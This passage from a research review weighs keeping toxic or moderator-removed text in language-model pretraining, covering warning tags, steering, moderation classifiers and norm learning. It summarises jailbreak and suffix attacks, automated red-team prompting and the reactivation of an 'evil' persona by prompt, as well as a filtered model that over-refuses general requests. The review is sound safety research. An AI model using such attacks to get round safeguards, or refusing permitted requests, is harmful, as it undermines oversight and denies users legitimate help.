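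These results are good evidence for keeping harmful material in some form, but weaker evidence for labels. More than half of the improvement over raw data came from rewriting, refusals and lessons, before any tags were added. The last step added the tags and the search together, so the table doesn't show how much the tags would help with ordinary generation. The table also has no model trained on harmful text with only tags added, which would be the closest match to keeping removed comments with a label. Rewriting may not suit removed comments, since something like a referral link is hard to turn into educational text.

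When Maini and colleagues added the tags only in fine-tuning, the attack success rate after the mathematics training was about 30%, nearly four times as high as when the tags were present during pretraining. Korbak and colleagues also found that late tagging works less well. Tags added in fine-tuning may still be useful to a company that hosts its own model. *A Generative Approach to LLM Harmfulness Mitigation with Red Flag Tokens* (2025) describes a model fine-tuned to write a warning token when its output becomes harmful. The developer can store this training in a small separate module and reattach it after a customer's fine-tuning has weakened the model's protections.

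### When to introduce labelled text

Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) studied timing in *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, using the same data and model size. Each model began with safe documents only. The researchers added the rewritten text, refusals and tags after 0%, 20% or 60% of the 600 billion training tokens, or not at all.

The best starting point depended on how the model generated text. With Safe Beam Search, starting at 0% usually gave the lowest attack success rates, including after fine-tuning on mathematics. With ordinary generation, starting at 20% or 60% was generally better, and 20% was best after the same fine-tuning. Sam and colleagues suggest that the search needs a strong link between the tag and unsafe text, which a model has more time to learn if the tags are there from the start. They also found that starting early made it easier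 for a simple classifier to separate safe from unsafe text using the model's internal activations.

One exception came when the researchers attacked the models with suffixes, strings of characters that a program optimises to make a model comply. With Safe Beam Search, the models that started at 20% or 60% resisted these attacks significantly better than the one that started at 0%. A developer who expects determined attackers might therefore choose a later start, even when using the search. Timing had little effect on over-refusal.

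Models that started earlier also saw more of the added material, so the effects of timing and quantity are hard to separate. Sam and colleagues point out, though, that more material did not consistently make a model safer. A bigger limitation for many developers is that none of these models learned from unlabelled harmful text first, as most existing models have.

Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026) come closer to that situation in *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*. Their labels were comments, about 53 tokens long on average, that a language model wrote about each document in light of a written set of values. They added these to every document that Maini and colleagues' classifier scored 3 or higher, and to an equal amount of harmless text. They trained some 3-billion-parameter models with the comments throughout pretraining, and another with them only in the last stage, after ordinary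 training on the same harmful documents.

All the models trained with comments resisted jailbreaks better than an unmodified model and one trained without the harmful documents. Adding the comments only in the last stage was enough for this, and worked better than adding them only from the start. For moral dilemmas, an early start mattered, and late comments brought no improvement. So labelling text may still help after a model has learned from it, at least if the aim is to make the model refuse harmful requests. But the last stage of pretraining involves far more text than fine-tuning does, and Minder and colleagues also designed their post-training to match the comments.

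### Who controls the tag

The best results in most of these experiments depend on how the model is run after training. Prabhumoye and colleagues needed the non-toxic instruction, and Maini and colleagues needed Safe Beam Search, which takes more computing than writing a single answer. A company can require either for a model on its own servers, but anyone who downloads an open-weight model can leave out the search or, as Prabhumoye and colleagues acknowledge, use the toxic tag to ask for toxic text. Filtering the training data doesn't add a setting that users can change in this way.

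Even when the company controls the tag, a prompt may bring out what the model learned from text with that tag. Korbak and colleagues had another language model write hostile prompts over ten rounds, building on those that worked best. The tagged model's output stayed up to ten times less toxic than an ordinary model's, but its toxicity kept rising through the tenth round without levelling off.

Fine-tuning experiments also support the objection from Chen and colleagues that a jailbreak might still draw out harmful text that a model learned with a warning. *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) reports on models trained to write insecure code under an instruction that called them malicious and evil. Without the instruction, the models rarely misbehaved, but telling them "You are evil" brought the bad behaviour back fairly easily. Even instructions that only mentioned writing code did so to some extent.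 *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (2026) notes a similar problem with a "quarantine" token that other researchers used late in pretraining, which nearby cues could reactivate.

Castillo and colleagues tried to fix this by keeping labels out of the text. In their 3-billion-parameter model, the labels go into a separate component that influences the writing but can't be changed by the text. They steered the model towards various topics and had an automated attacker write prompts to undo the steering. The model kept 92% of the effect, while Qwen2.5-3B, steered by a written instruction, kept 26%. Most of the topics were harmless, so this is only indirect evidence about safety. The method also offers little protection for open-weight models, because attacks on the model's internals weakened the steering about as much as they weakened other methods.

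### One definition of harm

A model can learn from a label only the distinction that the labeller made. Maini and colleagues started with scores that GPT-4o-mini assigned using a written description of harm, then tuned their classifiers to catch as much harmful text as possible, even though this produced false alarms. One model they tested as a scorer rated an article about a student's robotic sunglasses 4 out of 5 for harm, on the grounds of self-harm and "potential radiation exposure". They chose a different model, but their final combination of classifiers also scored too many safe documents as harmful.

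The warning tag worked well despite such errors, which suggests that labels can help without being very accurate. But if much of the tagged text is harmless, the tag partly marks sensitive subjects rather than harm, and a search that avoids it may avoid those subjects too.

Ye and colleagues judged about 28% of removed comments offensive, and about 20% of those that moderators had kept. If those shares held generally and comments were tagged as removed or kept, a model writing under the "kept" tag would still be offensive about 20% of the time. Without tags, it would be offensive 20.1% of the time, because moderators remove so few comments that the kept ones make up nearly the whole collection. A removal tag alone would therefore do almost nothing to make a model more polite, although it might help in threads where removals are common.

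Separate tags for separate removal reasons would probably work better, so that a developer could steer away from insults without steering away from posts by new accounts. Castillo and colleagues used 844 labels, partly because a developer who picks a few in advance and later needs another has to train again from scratch. But labelling a collection large enough to use each document only once would have taken about half as much computing as the training itself. Using moderators' stated reasons would take much less, but most comments in the public moderation logs had no usable reason attached.

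## The case for using removals to teach norms

A warning tag applies one definition of harm to every text, but online communities enforce different standards. *PluRule* (Kachwala, Truong and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a joke insult about someone's looks, which r/RoastMe encourages and most other subreddits would treat as uncivil. A developer might therefore use removals to teach a model what each community accepts.

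Supporters argue that many norms are unwritten and many written rules are vague. Moderators have to decide what "be civil" or "no low-effort posts" means for a particular comment, and their decisions show how they interpret these rules. A model that learned from enough of these decisions might help moderators sort through reports, warn users that a draft is likely to break a rule, or write replies that suit a particular forum.

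### What the written rules leave out

If the rules covered everything that moderators enforce, a developer could paste them into the prompt and ignore the removals. Kachwala and colleagues tested how well that works. They collected 13,371 cases in which a human moderator replied to a comment to say which rule it broke. They paired each with a comment under the same post that no moderator had replied to. A model received the subreddit's description, its full list of rules and the conversation, then chose the broken rule or "no rules broken". Choosing "no rules broken" every time would score 50%.

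OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored about 58%. It did best on rules about civility (69%) and self-promotion (63%), which many communities enforce in similar ways. On rules about relevance, evidence and low effort, it scored between 43% and 47%, lower than it would have scored by never flagging anything.

The 58% understates how often GPT-5.2 detects a violation, because the model gets credit only for choosing the rule the moderator cited. In one r/santamonica thread, a user accused someone of working for a hotel's owner and insulted the owner too. The moderator cited a rule against calling people paid shills. GPT-5.2 chose "Respect other redditors" and got no credit, although it had correctly flagged a violation.

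Kim, Beniwal and colleagues (2025), in *Decoding the Rule Book*, found that ChatGPT predicted removals no better on average with a subreddit's written rules than with only its name. This is weaker evidence than it seems, partly because one prompt was about whether moderators would remove the comment and the other was about whether the rules prohibited it. The comments were also from 2016 and 2017, while the rules came from Reddit's data interface, which supplies only current rules, according to Kachwala and colleagues. Some of the rules were probably years newer than the moderators' decisions.

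It is also hard to tell from a list of rules which ones matter. Park and colleagues found that communities have many rules about format and content, but most rules were not enforced, and the removals in their dataset were more concentrated on incivility and harassment.

### One removal as training data

Suppose a moderator removes a reply from an invented gardening forum.

| Part of the record | Content |
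|---|---|
| Community | A forum for beginners who garden on balconies |
| Rule | "Rule 3: Be helpful" |
| Thread | "My basil has gone yellow. What am I doing wrong?" |
| Comment | "Basil costs two dollars. Buy another one." |
| Action | Removed by a moderator |
| Reason | "Rule 3. Answer the question or scroll past." |
| A reply that stayed up | "Probably too much water. Let the top of the soil dry out first." |

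The removed comment contains no insult, and a toxicity classifier would probably pass it. The moderator's reason also adds something to the rule, namely that people in this forum who can't help shouldn't reply.

A developer can use the record to train a model to predict violations. The developer gives the model the community's name, the rule, the thread and the comment, and trains it to output "breaks the rule". Training also requires examples where the comment doesn't break the rule. Park and colleagues made some by pairing the same rule with a comment that moderators had left up, and others by pairing the removed comment with the wrong rule from the same subreddit. Here, the comment about buying new basil might be paired with "No photos of pets". Without examples like that, a model could learn to ignore the rule and classify the comment alone.

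The record can also become a pair of replies for preference training, with the question about basil as the prompt, the advice about watering as the better answer, and the removed comment as the worse one. But the replies differ in several ways. One names a cause and the other mentions money, and a single pair isn't enough to determine which difference mattered to the moderator.

A model is less likely to confuse what a community permits with what it likes if each removed comment in its training data is paired with one that was unpopular but allowed. Kachwala and colleagues matched each violation with a surviving comment, looking first for one that shared as much of the conversation as possible and then favouring low vote scores. They used this method to build a test, but it would also suit training pairs.

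The third option is to train the model to read the record and write an **explanation**, such as "This forum expects replies to help beginners, and this one dismisses the question." These explanations resemble the moral lessons that Maini and colleagues generated from harmful pages, but they start from a moderator's decision.

Few removals come with a usable reason, so a developer might ask a language model to supply the missing ones. The model's reasons would be plausible but might not be the moderators' own. *MoMoE* (2025) describes a moderation system that combines several models and uses GPT-4o to explain each decision. Its developers checked 120 explanations and judged all of them faithful to the system's record of how it decided. Such explanations help people audit the system, but they aren't evidence of why a human moderator would have removed the comment.

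In any of these formats, the example has to include the community's name. Otherwise the model may learn that telling someone to replace a dying plant is wrong everywhere.

### How well models predict removals

Park and colleagues trained some of the first models for this in 2021, using BERT and the NORMVIO dataset. They scored the models by F1, which combines precision and recall and is 1 for a perfect classifier. Their best model reached 0.79, about 50% higher than models that ignored the context, and adding the subreddit's name helped most.

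Part of that gain came from learning how each community labels violations. In r/classicwow, a user told someone to "get over it you stupid idiot". A model given only the comment labelled it harassment, while the model also given the subreddit labelled it incivility, as the moderator had. Park and colleagues suggest that the second model had learned which rules the subreddit has, since none of the eight is about harassment. Learning which rules exist improves the score but teaches the model nothing new about what the community tolerates.

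*Asking For It* (Samory, Pamfile and colleagues, 2025) uses data from Lemmy, a network of volunteer-run forums with public moderation logs, to get a fuller record than NORMVIO, which includes only removals with a cited rule. The dataset contains 19,016 removed comments whose text was still available and 21,518 comments that moderators had not removed. It excludes comments that moderators had removed in bulk or later restored, and includes the community's rules as they stood at the time of each removal.

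Samory and colleagues trained small models to pick the broken rule from a community's full list of rules. The models did better than earlier systems, even on communities and rules that were not in the training data, though their performance fell in those cases. A community could therefore add or reword a rule without retraining the model.

Kim and colleagues provide the best evidence that models can learn local standards from removals. They took the large set of removed comments that Chandrasekharan and Gilbert had used and added ordinary comments from late 2016, so that about half the data for each of 97 subreddits was removed text. The table also gives the AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random removed comment above a random ordinary one. Guessing would give 0.5.

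| Model | F1 | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| BERT, trained separately on each subreddit | 0.81 | 0.90 |
| BERT, trained on pooled data without subreddit names | 0.73 | 0.80 |
| ChatGPT, given the subreddit's name | 0.70 | 0.72 |
| ChatGPT, given the written rules | 0.68 | 0.63 |
| ChatGPT, given neither | 0.56 | 0.59 |

ChatGPT's F1 score of 0.70 is poor, since flagging every comment in a balanced test gives 0.67. The difference between the two BERT models matters more for training. A developer who pools removals from many communities without recording where each came from teaches a model an average standard that may not match any community's own.

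Kim and colleagues also wanted to know what the separate models had learned. They trained a version of BERT that could judge short phrases:

1. Cut each comment into two parts at random. "You asked a stupid question" might become "a stupid" and "You asked … question".
2. Score each part without showing the model the other part.
3. Add the scores and adjust the model so that the total better predicts whether moderators removed the comment.
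4. After training, score thousands of phrases on their own and compare the results between subreddits.

In r/fantasyfootball, phrases such as "thinking about starting" strongly predicted removal. The subreddit bans separate threads about a user's own team, and these phrases probably come from people asking for advice about their teams. Giving ChatGPT the subreddit's written rules raised its F1 score from 0.32 to 0.48, but a BERT model trained on the subreddit's removals reached 0.82.

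In r/Games, comments that named certain companies or games were more likely to be removed. Kim and colleagues read the comments and found that moderators had often removed criticism of game companies, apparently because they thought it added nothing to the discussion. Someone would be unlikely to guess this from rules like "be civil" or "no low-quality comments".

The models also learned crude shortcuts. Kim and colleagues generated 50 comments that mentioned a "mod" without criticising anyone, and 16 of 60 subreddit models flagged all 50. In 16% of subreddits, moderators had removed more than 90% of the comments in the dataset that contained the word. That exaggerates the real rate, because half the dataset is removed text. If moderators normally remove 5% of comments, the figure Kim and colleagues give, a 90% removal rate in the balanced data corresponds to about 32% on the live site. A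 model that flags every mention of a moderator would then be wrong about two times in three.

Training on past decisions has usually worked better than asking a larger model to judge. In *SLM-Mod*, Zhan, Goyal and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned small language models on comments from 15 subreddits. On average, these models had 11.5% higher accuracy and 25.7% higher recall than much larger models given no examples. Giving the larger models a few examples helped only slightly.

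The choice of examples may matter. In *Benchmarking System One Models in Online Moderation*, Mazzoni and Failla (2026) gave two models the five past cases most similar to each new comment, with their outcomes. Both models return a choice or a probability rather than text. Jev generally got better at identifying the broken rule, even when it already had all the written rules, while Laya often just became more or less willing to flag comments.

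Jev's improvement suggests that past decisions contain information that the rules lack. It also means a developer may be able to use that information without training on it. A searchable record is easier to correct than a trained model when moderators reverse a decision or a community changes its mind.

### Writing what a community accepts

Predicting removals helps screen drafts, but a developer may want a model to write suitable replies in the first place. In *Density-Guided Response Optimization*, Gerard and Volkova (2026) try to teach this using only replies a community accepts, with no removals as negative examples. They start from the idea that accepted replies to similar posts tend to resemble each other.

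The method turns each post and reply into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers.

1. For a new post, find the most similar earlier posts and collect the replies to them.
2. Measure how close each candidate reply is to the collected ones.
3. Treat the candidate in the more crowded region as the better answer and the other as the worse one.
4. Use these pairs in direct preference optimisation, the method for training on ranked answers.

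The score for a candidate *x* is its average closeness to the *n* collected replies:

score(x) = (1/n) × Σ exp(−dⱼ² / 2σ²)

Here dⱼ is the distance from the candidate to reply j, and σ sets how quickly closeness falls with distance. If σ is 1 and there are three collected replies, a candidate at distances 0.5, 1 and 1 scores about 0.70, and one at distances 2, 2 and 3 scores about 0.09. The method marks the first as better, although nobody has compared them.

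Gerard and Volkova checked the scores against upvotes in seven subreddits. Users preferred the higher-scoring reply in 57% to 72% of pairs, depending on the subreddit. A model trained on human preferences matched users' choices in 65% to 80% of pairs. The method worked better when the votes clearly favoured one reply.

They then trained a 2.8-billion-parameter model for eating disorder support communities and for Russian-language groups that document armed conflict. Asking people in these communities to rank replies could be harmful or unethical, which is one reason to learn from existing text. Language models used as judges chose the new method's replies over those from ordinary fine-tuning on community text in about 54% to 58% of comparisons, a fairly small advantage. The comparisons were based on relevance and authenticity, so a reply that sounded like the community could win even if its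 advice was bad.

If this approach proves reliable, it weakens the case for training on removals. A developer could discard every removed comment and still learn something about a community's norms from what remains. But the score measures how typical a reply is, and an unusual reply may be acceptable. Some violations are very common, such as questions about one's own fantasy football team. Removals might help a model distinguish rare replies from forbidden ones, but Gerard and Volkova didn't compare their method with one that used removals.

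Accepted comments also range from those a community barely tolerates to those it likes best. *VASTU* (Goyal, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models could recognise the favourites. It used 75,000 comments from 15 subreddits, dating from 2016 and 2017, and excluded any that users had deleted or moderators had removed. Half had vote scores in their subreddit's top 5%, and half were below its 70th percentile.

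Goyal and colleagues found that the best prompted model, GPT-4o, reached an AUC of 0.62 when the prompt included the parent comment. A version of BERT trained separately on each subreddit averaged 0.74, and two small language models fine-tuned on the subreddits reached 0.70 and 0.71 with the parent comment. Asking models to reason step by step did not consistently improve results. Choosing the least toxic comments did worse than guessing, with an AUC of 0.45.

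With a plain prompt, the models missed more than 80% of the comments that communities had voted up. GPT-4o often rejected short jokes, casual swearing and references that only regulars would understand. In r/AskHistorians, however, models sometimes accepted answers that sounded authoritative but were wrong.

The 80% figure probably overstates how badly the models perform. The prompt asked whether a comment was in the top 5% of its community, but half the test comments were. A model that applied the 5% threshold literally would rarely answer yes. A prompt built around a standard list of human values reduced the misses by nearly 30 percentage points, though the models still recognised valued comments less well than models trained on each community.

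A model learns different things from votes and removals. If trained only on removals, it could learn to write answers that r/AskHistorians moderators wouldn't remove but that nobody there would value. Votes are also imperfect evidence of what a community values, since early comments get more attention and people tend to vote as others have.

### Learning norms from silence

The main objection to learning norms from enforcement is that a sanction rarely shows what caused it. *Reading the Room* (Wynn, Satija and colleagues, 2026) tested this objection with 48 invented norms that a model was unlikely to know from pretraining. One required a star symbol in every message, and another required messages to begin with the made-up word "gramblix".

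In each test, an AI agent joined two others that were discussing difficult exam questions. The other two followed a hidden norm and shared their reasoning only if the newcomer's last message had followed it too. Otherwise they answered "No response." The newcomer had 50 questions, with three rounds of discussion for each, and watched the others more often at the start.

An agent that just kept a record of its last ten discussions mostly failed to learn the norm, and its accuracy on the exam questions stayed below 30%. Even Claude Sonnet was largely unable to follow the norms in this set-up. The researchers then added separate components for working out and applying a norm, which they call normative modules. They tried four designs:

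- **Direct editing** rewrites the newcomer's message to match the other agents' conversations.
- **Infer and edit** first describes the norm in words, then rewrites the message to fit.
- **Theory of mind** keeps a running estimate of what each agent believes the norm to be.
- **Contrastive inference** compares messages that followed the norm with messages that other agents ignored.

These helped a lot, but unevenly. Direct editing followed the norm about 61% of the time on average. The infer-and-edit design followed it 12% of the time with GPT-5 nano and 63% with the larger Gemma 4 31B. Norms that required adding a symbol or phrase were followed most often, at 61%, while norms that required using a word an exact number of times were followed only 17% of the time.

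Some of the improvement may have come from better instructions. The newcomer's own prompt included an instruction to restart the conversation constructively if others wouldn't engage, but no mention of a norm. The prompts for the infer-and-edit and contrastive designs included an explicit statement that there was a hidden norm to find.

The more serious problem was that agents copied irrelevant habits along with the norm. Wynn and colleagues gave the other agents habits unrelated to the norm, such as using the word "velmish". Agents that followed the norm more often also copied more of these habits. Paying attention to sanctions reduced the copying but didn't stop it. One module correctly identified a lightning symbol as required, but also listed a star and two irrelevant words as required.

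Newcomer agents didn't become more selective when copying the other agents' habits had a drawback. Wynn and colleagues limited replies to 200 words and gave the other agents long-winded habits, such as opening with a sonnet. With Gemma 4 31B, the newcomer's accuracy and norm-following both fell by more than half. They contrast this with children, who also copy pointless actions but do so less when copying has a drawback.

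This experiment tests learning during interaction, with the model's weights fixed. It is good evidence that a chatbot joining a forum can't be expected to work out the norms from unexplained removals. Moderators who want an AI agent to behave well should give it the rules and tell it which one it broke.

The result is less relevant to training on removals, because Wynn and colleagues' agents could remember only ten discussions, while Kim and colleagues' models learned from a median of about 18,000 comments per subreddit. In a sample that large, a habit equally common in removed and surviving comments should have little effect.

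When an irrelevant feature really does occur more often in removed comments, as "mod" did, more data won't teach a model to ignore it. A developer needs examples that break the pattern, such as comments that mention moderators and stayed up. Approvals in public moderation logs could supply some of these.

### Whether the norm is a good one

A model can learn to predict moderators' decisions, follow a norm in its own writing, or judge whether the norm is good, and success at one doesn't guarantee success at the others. Suppose a forum's moderators remove every complaint about themselves. A classifier could learn to predict those removals almost perfectly, and a chatbot trained on pairs of replies could learn never to criticise the moderators. Neither would have learned whether the ban keeps discussions on topic or protects moderators who abuse their position.

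Removal records can't establish whether a rule is good, since they show only what moderators did. A developer would need other evidence, such as what members think of the rule and whom it harms. Moderators' explanations help a little, because people can examine and reject the stated reasons. But a model trained to repeat those reasons may learn to defend bad rules fluently.

Gerard and Volkova make a similar point about learning from accepted text. Their method reproduces whatever norms a community has, including harmful ones, and any correction has to come from outside. Members who read but never post and people who have already left have no influence on what the model learns, while groups that coordinate their votes can have too much. They advise against using the method to align general-purpose models.

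These risks are greatest when removals shape how a model behaves, so predicting removals seems the safer use in a general chatbot. It's useful for the chatbot to predict that insults will be welcome on r/RoastMe, as long as it doesn't start insulting people elsewhere. Training on pairs of removed and surviving replies makes more sense for a model used in one community, where members can see what it has learned and object.

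## Must a model have read bad text to recognise and refuse it?

A model that follows a community's norms has to recognise comments that break them, and a chatbot has to recognise requests for abuse to refuse them. Leaving removed text out of pretraining might make both harder. Researchers have reached opposite conclusions, partly because they tested different abilities. Some measured whether a model can tell toxic text from harmless text, and others measured how easily a developer can stop a model from writing toxic text or teach it which requests to refuse.

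### An early trade-off

Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023), in *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, found that filtering out toxic documents makes a model less toxic but also worse at recognising toxicity. They trained models of 1.5 billion parameters on C4, the web collection that Welbl and colleagues also filtered, after removing documents that scored above a chosen toxicity threshold on Perspective. They measured toxic writing by having each model continue a set of prompts, and recognition by fine-tuning each model on labelled examples of hateful and offensive text, then testing it on new ones. They also tried an inverse filter, which drops the least toxic documents.

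The table shows changes relative to a model trained on all the data. The figures are averages over three tests of toxic writing and four of recognition.

| Documents dropped | Data kept | Change in toxic writing | Change in recognition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score above 0.9 | 95% | −9.0% | −0.9% |
| Score above 0.5 | 76% | −35.0% | −1.8% |
| Score above 0.3 | 61% | −52.1% | −5.2% |
| Least toxic (score below 0.06) | 92% | +15.6% | +1.4% |

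A 35% cut in toxic writing seems worth a 1.8% loss in recognition. Only the strictest filter hurt recognition much, mostly on DynaHate, a collection of hate speech designed to fool classifiers. In DynaHate's last round, the AUC fell from 0.84 to 0.76. On ToxiGen, a collection of subtler, machine-written statements about minority groups, it fell only from 0.91 to 0.90.

The fine-tuning examples contained plenty of hateful text, so all of these models had read some before the test. The experiment therefore shows that toxic text in pretraining improves a classifier, but not that a model needs it to recognise abuse at all. Even after the strictest filter, fine-tuned models reached an AUC of about 0.9 on two of the four tests.

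The strictest filter also removed almost two-fifths of the data, so some of the harm could come from having less training text. Longpre and colleagues raise this possibility for their question-answering tests, where the same filter lowered scores by 2.7% on average. It seems less likely to explain the results for recognition, which improved by 1.8% when they filtered by quality instead and discarded more than half the data. The comparison is imperfect, though, because the quality filter removed the worst-written text.

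*Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs* (2026) describes a better control, though it used very small models and did not test recognition. Removing every toxic or hateful sentence from a small training collection, about 3.4% of the total, made the model less biased and slightly worse at general tasks. Removing the same number of non-toxic sentences instead reduced general performance by the same amount but lowered bias less. The loss of general ability therefore seems to come from having less text, while the change in bias comes from losing the toxic text in particular.

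The closest evidence on removed text comes from HateBERT, a version of BERT trained further on text from communities that Reddit had banned. According to *Comparing the Performance of NLP Toolkits and Evaluation measures in Legal Tech*, HateBERT beat ordinary BERT on all three abusive-language datasets used to test it. But BERT had learned from Wikipedia and books, so some of the gain may have come from learning how people write on forums, and further training on harmless Reddit comments might also have helped.

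### Why a rare concept may be hard to control

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) go further than Longpre and colleagues. In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, they argue that adding toxic text to pretraining can make the finished model less toxic. They accept that the model will write more toxic text at first, but expect post-training to correct this tendency more easily.

Their argument depends on how a model represents concepts. As a model reads, it produces long lists of numbers called activations, and each list can be pictured as a point in a space with many dimensions. Researchers have found that some concepts correspond to directions in this space. If toxicity has a direction, a developer can steer the model away from toxic text by pushing its activations the opposite way as it writes.

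A model represents more concepts than it has dimensions, so concepts have to share directions to some extent, which researchers call superposition. Pushing the activations away from one concept then also pushes them away from others. Suppose the toxicity direction has an overlap of 0.9 with the direction for disagreement. Moving the activations 10 units away from toxicity also moves them 9 units away from disagreement, and the model may become unable to disagree politely. With an overlap of 0.2, the side effect would be only 2 units. (These numbers are invented.)

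Li and colleagues define the entanglement of a concept as its largest overlap with any other:

E(i) = max over j ≠ i of |vᵢ · vⱼ|

Here vᵢ is the direction of concept i, scaled to length 1. The product is 1 when two directions coincide and 0 when they are at right angles. Three concepts spread evenly over two dimensions each have an entanglement of 0.5. If two of them lie 20 degrees apart, their entanglement rises to 0.94.

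They hypothesise that this sharing is worst for rare concepts. To test this, they trained a tiny model with a four-dimensional internal space on 12 patterns, and varied how often some of the patterns occurred. With N concepts in M dimensions, the highest entanglement can't be lower than √((N − M) / ((N − 1)M)), which is 0.43 here. In practice, the common patterns averaged about 0.8. The rare ones were more entangled, but approached the same level as the researchers added more examples of them.

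Research on larger models gives some support for this. *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models* (2025) looked at facts, such as which city is the capital of which country. Models were much more likely to represent a type of fact as a simple direction if the names involved often occurred together in the pretraining text. But toxicity is much vaguer than a capital city, and it may not have a single direction. *Model Unlearning Objectives Vary for Distinct Language Functions* (2026) reports that the direction for toxicity changes substantially from one layer to the next. This complicates the claim but doesn't refute it, because Li and colleagues find a separate direction for each part of the model they steer.

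### Adding 4chan to the training data

For the main experiment, Li and colleagues trained Olmo-1B, an open model with about a billion parameters, on C4 and posts from the "politically incorrect" board of 4chan, an anonymous forum with few restrictions. They kept the amount of C4 constant and added enough 4chan text to make up between 0% and 25% of the total, in steps of 5%. They trained two models on each mixture.

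The more 4chan text a model was trained on, the more accurately it judged whether statements from ToxiGen were toxic, after seeing four examples. The researchers also trained a probe on each attention head, a small component that passes information between words. A probe is a simple classifier that uses a model's activations instead of its answers. On average, the probes were only about one percentage point more accurate with 25% 4chan text than with none. But more of the probes were very accurate, which matters because the researchers steer only the 30 heads with the most accurate probes.

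To see what the models had learned, researchers listed the 50 tokens closest to each model's toxicity direction. About 6 were toxic for the model trained without 4chan text, compared with about 11 for the model trained with it. The first model's list also included unrelated words such as "gnu" and "WorldCat".

The researchers then tried several ways of making the models less toxic. They gave each model 3,000 ToxiGen prompts and used Perspective to score its writing from 0 to 100, where lower is better.

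| Treatment after pretraining | Trained on C4 only | Trained with 10% 4chan text |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 |
| Prompt asking for respectful text | 32.1 | 29.1 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 39.3 | 37.6 |
| Preference training (DPO) | 38.9 | 27.5 |

Without treatment, the 4chan model was more toxic than the C4 model. Every treatment made it the less toxic of the two, but by very different amounts. With weak steering, it was less than half as toxic as the C4 model, and it was also clearly less toxic after preference training. After supervised fine-tuning, the difference was under two points, so a developer who relies mainly on that method would gain very little from the 4chan text.

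Under steering, toxicity was lowest when 4chan text made up 10% of the training data. It rose at higher shares, though it stayed below that of the C4 model. Li and colleagues would recommend far less than 25%, and say developers would have to find the right share for their own models.

Toxicity labels worked less well here than in the experiments by Prabhumoye and colleagues. Adding plain-English labels to the training text gave a score of 19.0 on ToxiGen, close to that of the weakly steered 4chan model. On Gehman and colleagues' RealToxicityPrompts, the labelled model scored 30.1, hardly better than the untreated C4 model at 31.2. If the labelled model was trained only on C4, it had few toxic passages to learn the label from.

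Strong steering badly damaged the 4chan model's fluency, despite the impressive results in the table. Its prediction loss, a measure of how poorly a model predicts ordinary text, rose from 2.62 to 3.23, which means it gave the actual next token only about half as much probability as before. The fairest comparison is between models with similar losses.

| Model and steering | Prediction loss | ToxiGen | RealToxicityPrompts |
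|---|---|---|---|
| C4 only, weak | 2.63 | 36.3 | 24.8 |
| 10% 4chan, weak | 2.65 | 16.3 | 20.1 |
| C4 only, strong | 2.88 | 19.8 | 13.3 |
| 10% 4chan, medium | 2.85 | 8.2 | 14.3 |

At the lower level of damage, the 4chan model was less toxic on both ToxiGen and RealToxicityPrompts. At the higher level, it was still less toxic on ToxiGen but slightly more toxic on RealToxicityPrompts. The benefit is real but smaller and less general than the ToxiGen scores suggest.

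Li and colleagues also tested resistance to attack, using 200 harmful requests and a program that searches for text that will make a model comply. Without steering, the attack worked on 80% of requests for the C4 model and 82% for the 4chan model, so training on toxic text did not by itself make the model more resistant. Strong steering lowered the rates to 46% and 38.5% respectively. The gap between the two models was then only 15 requests, which could be chance, and strong steering also damaged fluency the most.

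### Gaps in the design

Because the amount of C4 text stayed the same, the models trained on more 4chan text were also trained on more text overall, about 11% more when 4chan made up 10% of the total. Li and colleagues also compared models trained on equal amounts of text, but they tested those models only on general knowledge (MMLU), where accuracy stayed between 31% and 33%, and not on toxicity. Still, it's hard to see how 11% more text could account for a drop from 36.3 to 16.3.

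I would be more worried about the lack of a control with harmless forum posts, if the aim is to show that toxicity itself helps.

C4 consists of web pages, while 4chan posts are short and informal, as are many of the test prompts. A model trained on C4 and an equally large sample of friendly forum chat might also have become easier to steer.

The models were also small, and it is unclear how the result would carry over to large ones. A 10% share comes to roughly 2.2 billion tokens of 4chan text, which would be about 0.01% of a collection the size of Reflection AI's, with 23.8 trillion tokens. Even a carefully filtered collection of that size probably contains that much toxic text. Large models therefore already have enough if the number of examples is what matters, but they may not if toxic text has to make up a certain share of the total. The experiment with 12 patterns doesn't show which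 matters, because the rare patterns had both fewer examples and a smaller share.

Finally, 4chan text is a poor substitute for removed comments because no moderator selected it. Li and colleagues also treat the whole board as toxic, although it must include some harmless posts.

### Teaching a model to refuse medical questions

Rathi and Radford expected a model to be easier to control if it had already read the unwanted material. They tested this on the models they had trained without medical text, and the results surprised them.

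The first test measured recognition, using a probe fitted to each model to separate medical tokens from others. The filtered models did only slightly worse than a model trained on everything, and the gap narrowed as the models grew.

For the refusal test, they used chat models with 1.8 billion parameters and treated medicine as if it were forbidden. They fine-tuned each model to respond to common health questions with a one-sentence refusal and to answer general requests as usual. They then tested it on new questions of both kinds. They repeated the training three times.

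The model trained without medical tokens refused about twice as many of the new health questions as the model trained on everything, without refusing notably more of the other requests. Removing whole medical documents worked much worse. The resulting model refused general requests almost as often as health questions, so it had mostly learned to refuse regardless of topic.

This failure may depend on how the researchers taught refusal. When they trained the models to produce a single refusal marker instead of a sentence, the model trained without medical documents rarely refused general requests. It still refused slightly fewer health questions than the model trained on everything.

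Rathi and Radford also made the contrast easy by removing any medical questions from the general requests. A harder test would include questions close to the forbidden subject, such as how a plant fights infection. A model that refuses whatever looks unfamiliar might refuse those too.

### Unfamiliar subjects and familiar words

Rathi and Radford think these results are compatible with those of Longpre and colleagues and Li and colleagues, which they appear to contradict, because the models had to make different distinctions. To refuse medical questions, a model trained without medical tokens only has to separate material it has seen from material it hasn't. This doesn't work for toxic text such as "Those people are animals", because every word is familiar and the model has to learn that the combination is hostile.

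They checked this explanation with a finer distinction, fitting probes to separate research papers on neurology from papers on infectious disease. The models trained without medical tokens did substantially worse than the others, though they could still tell that both kinds of paper were medical. This is what one would expect if those models recognised medical text mainly by its unfamiliarity, but the test was small and used models of 61 million parameters.

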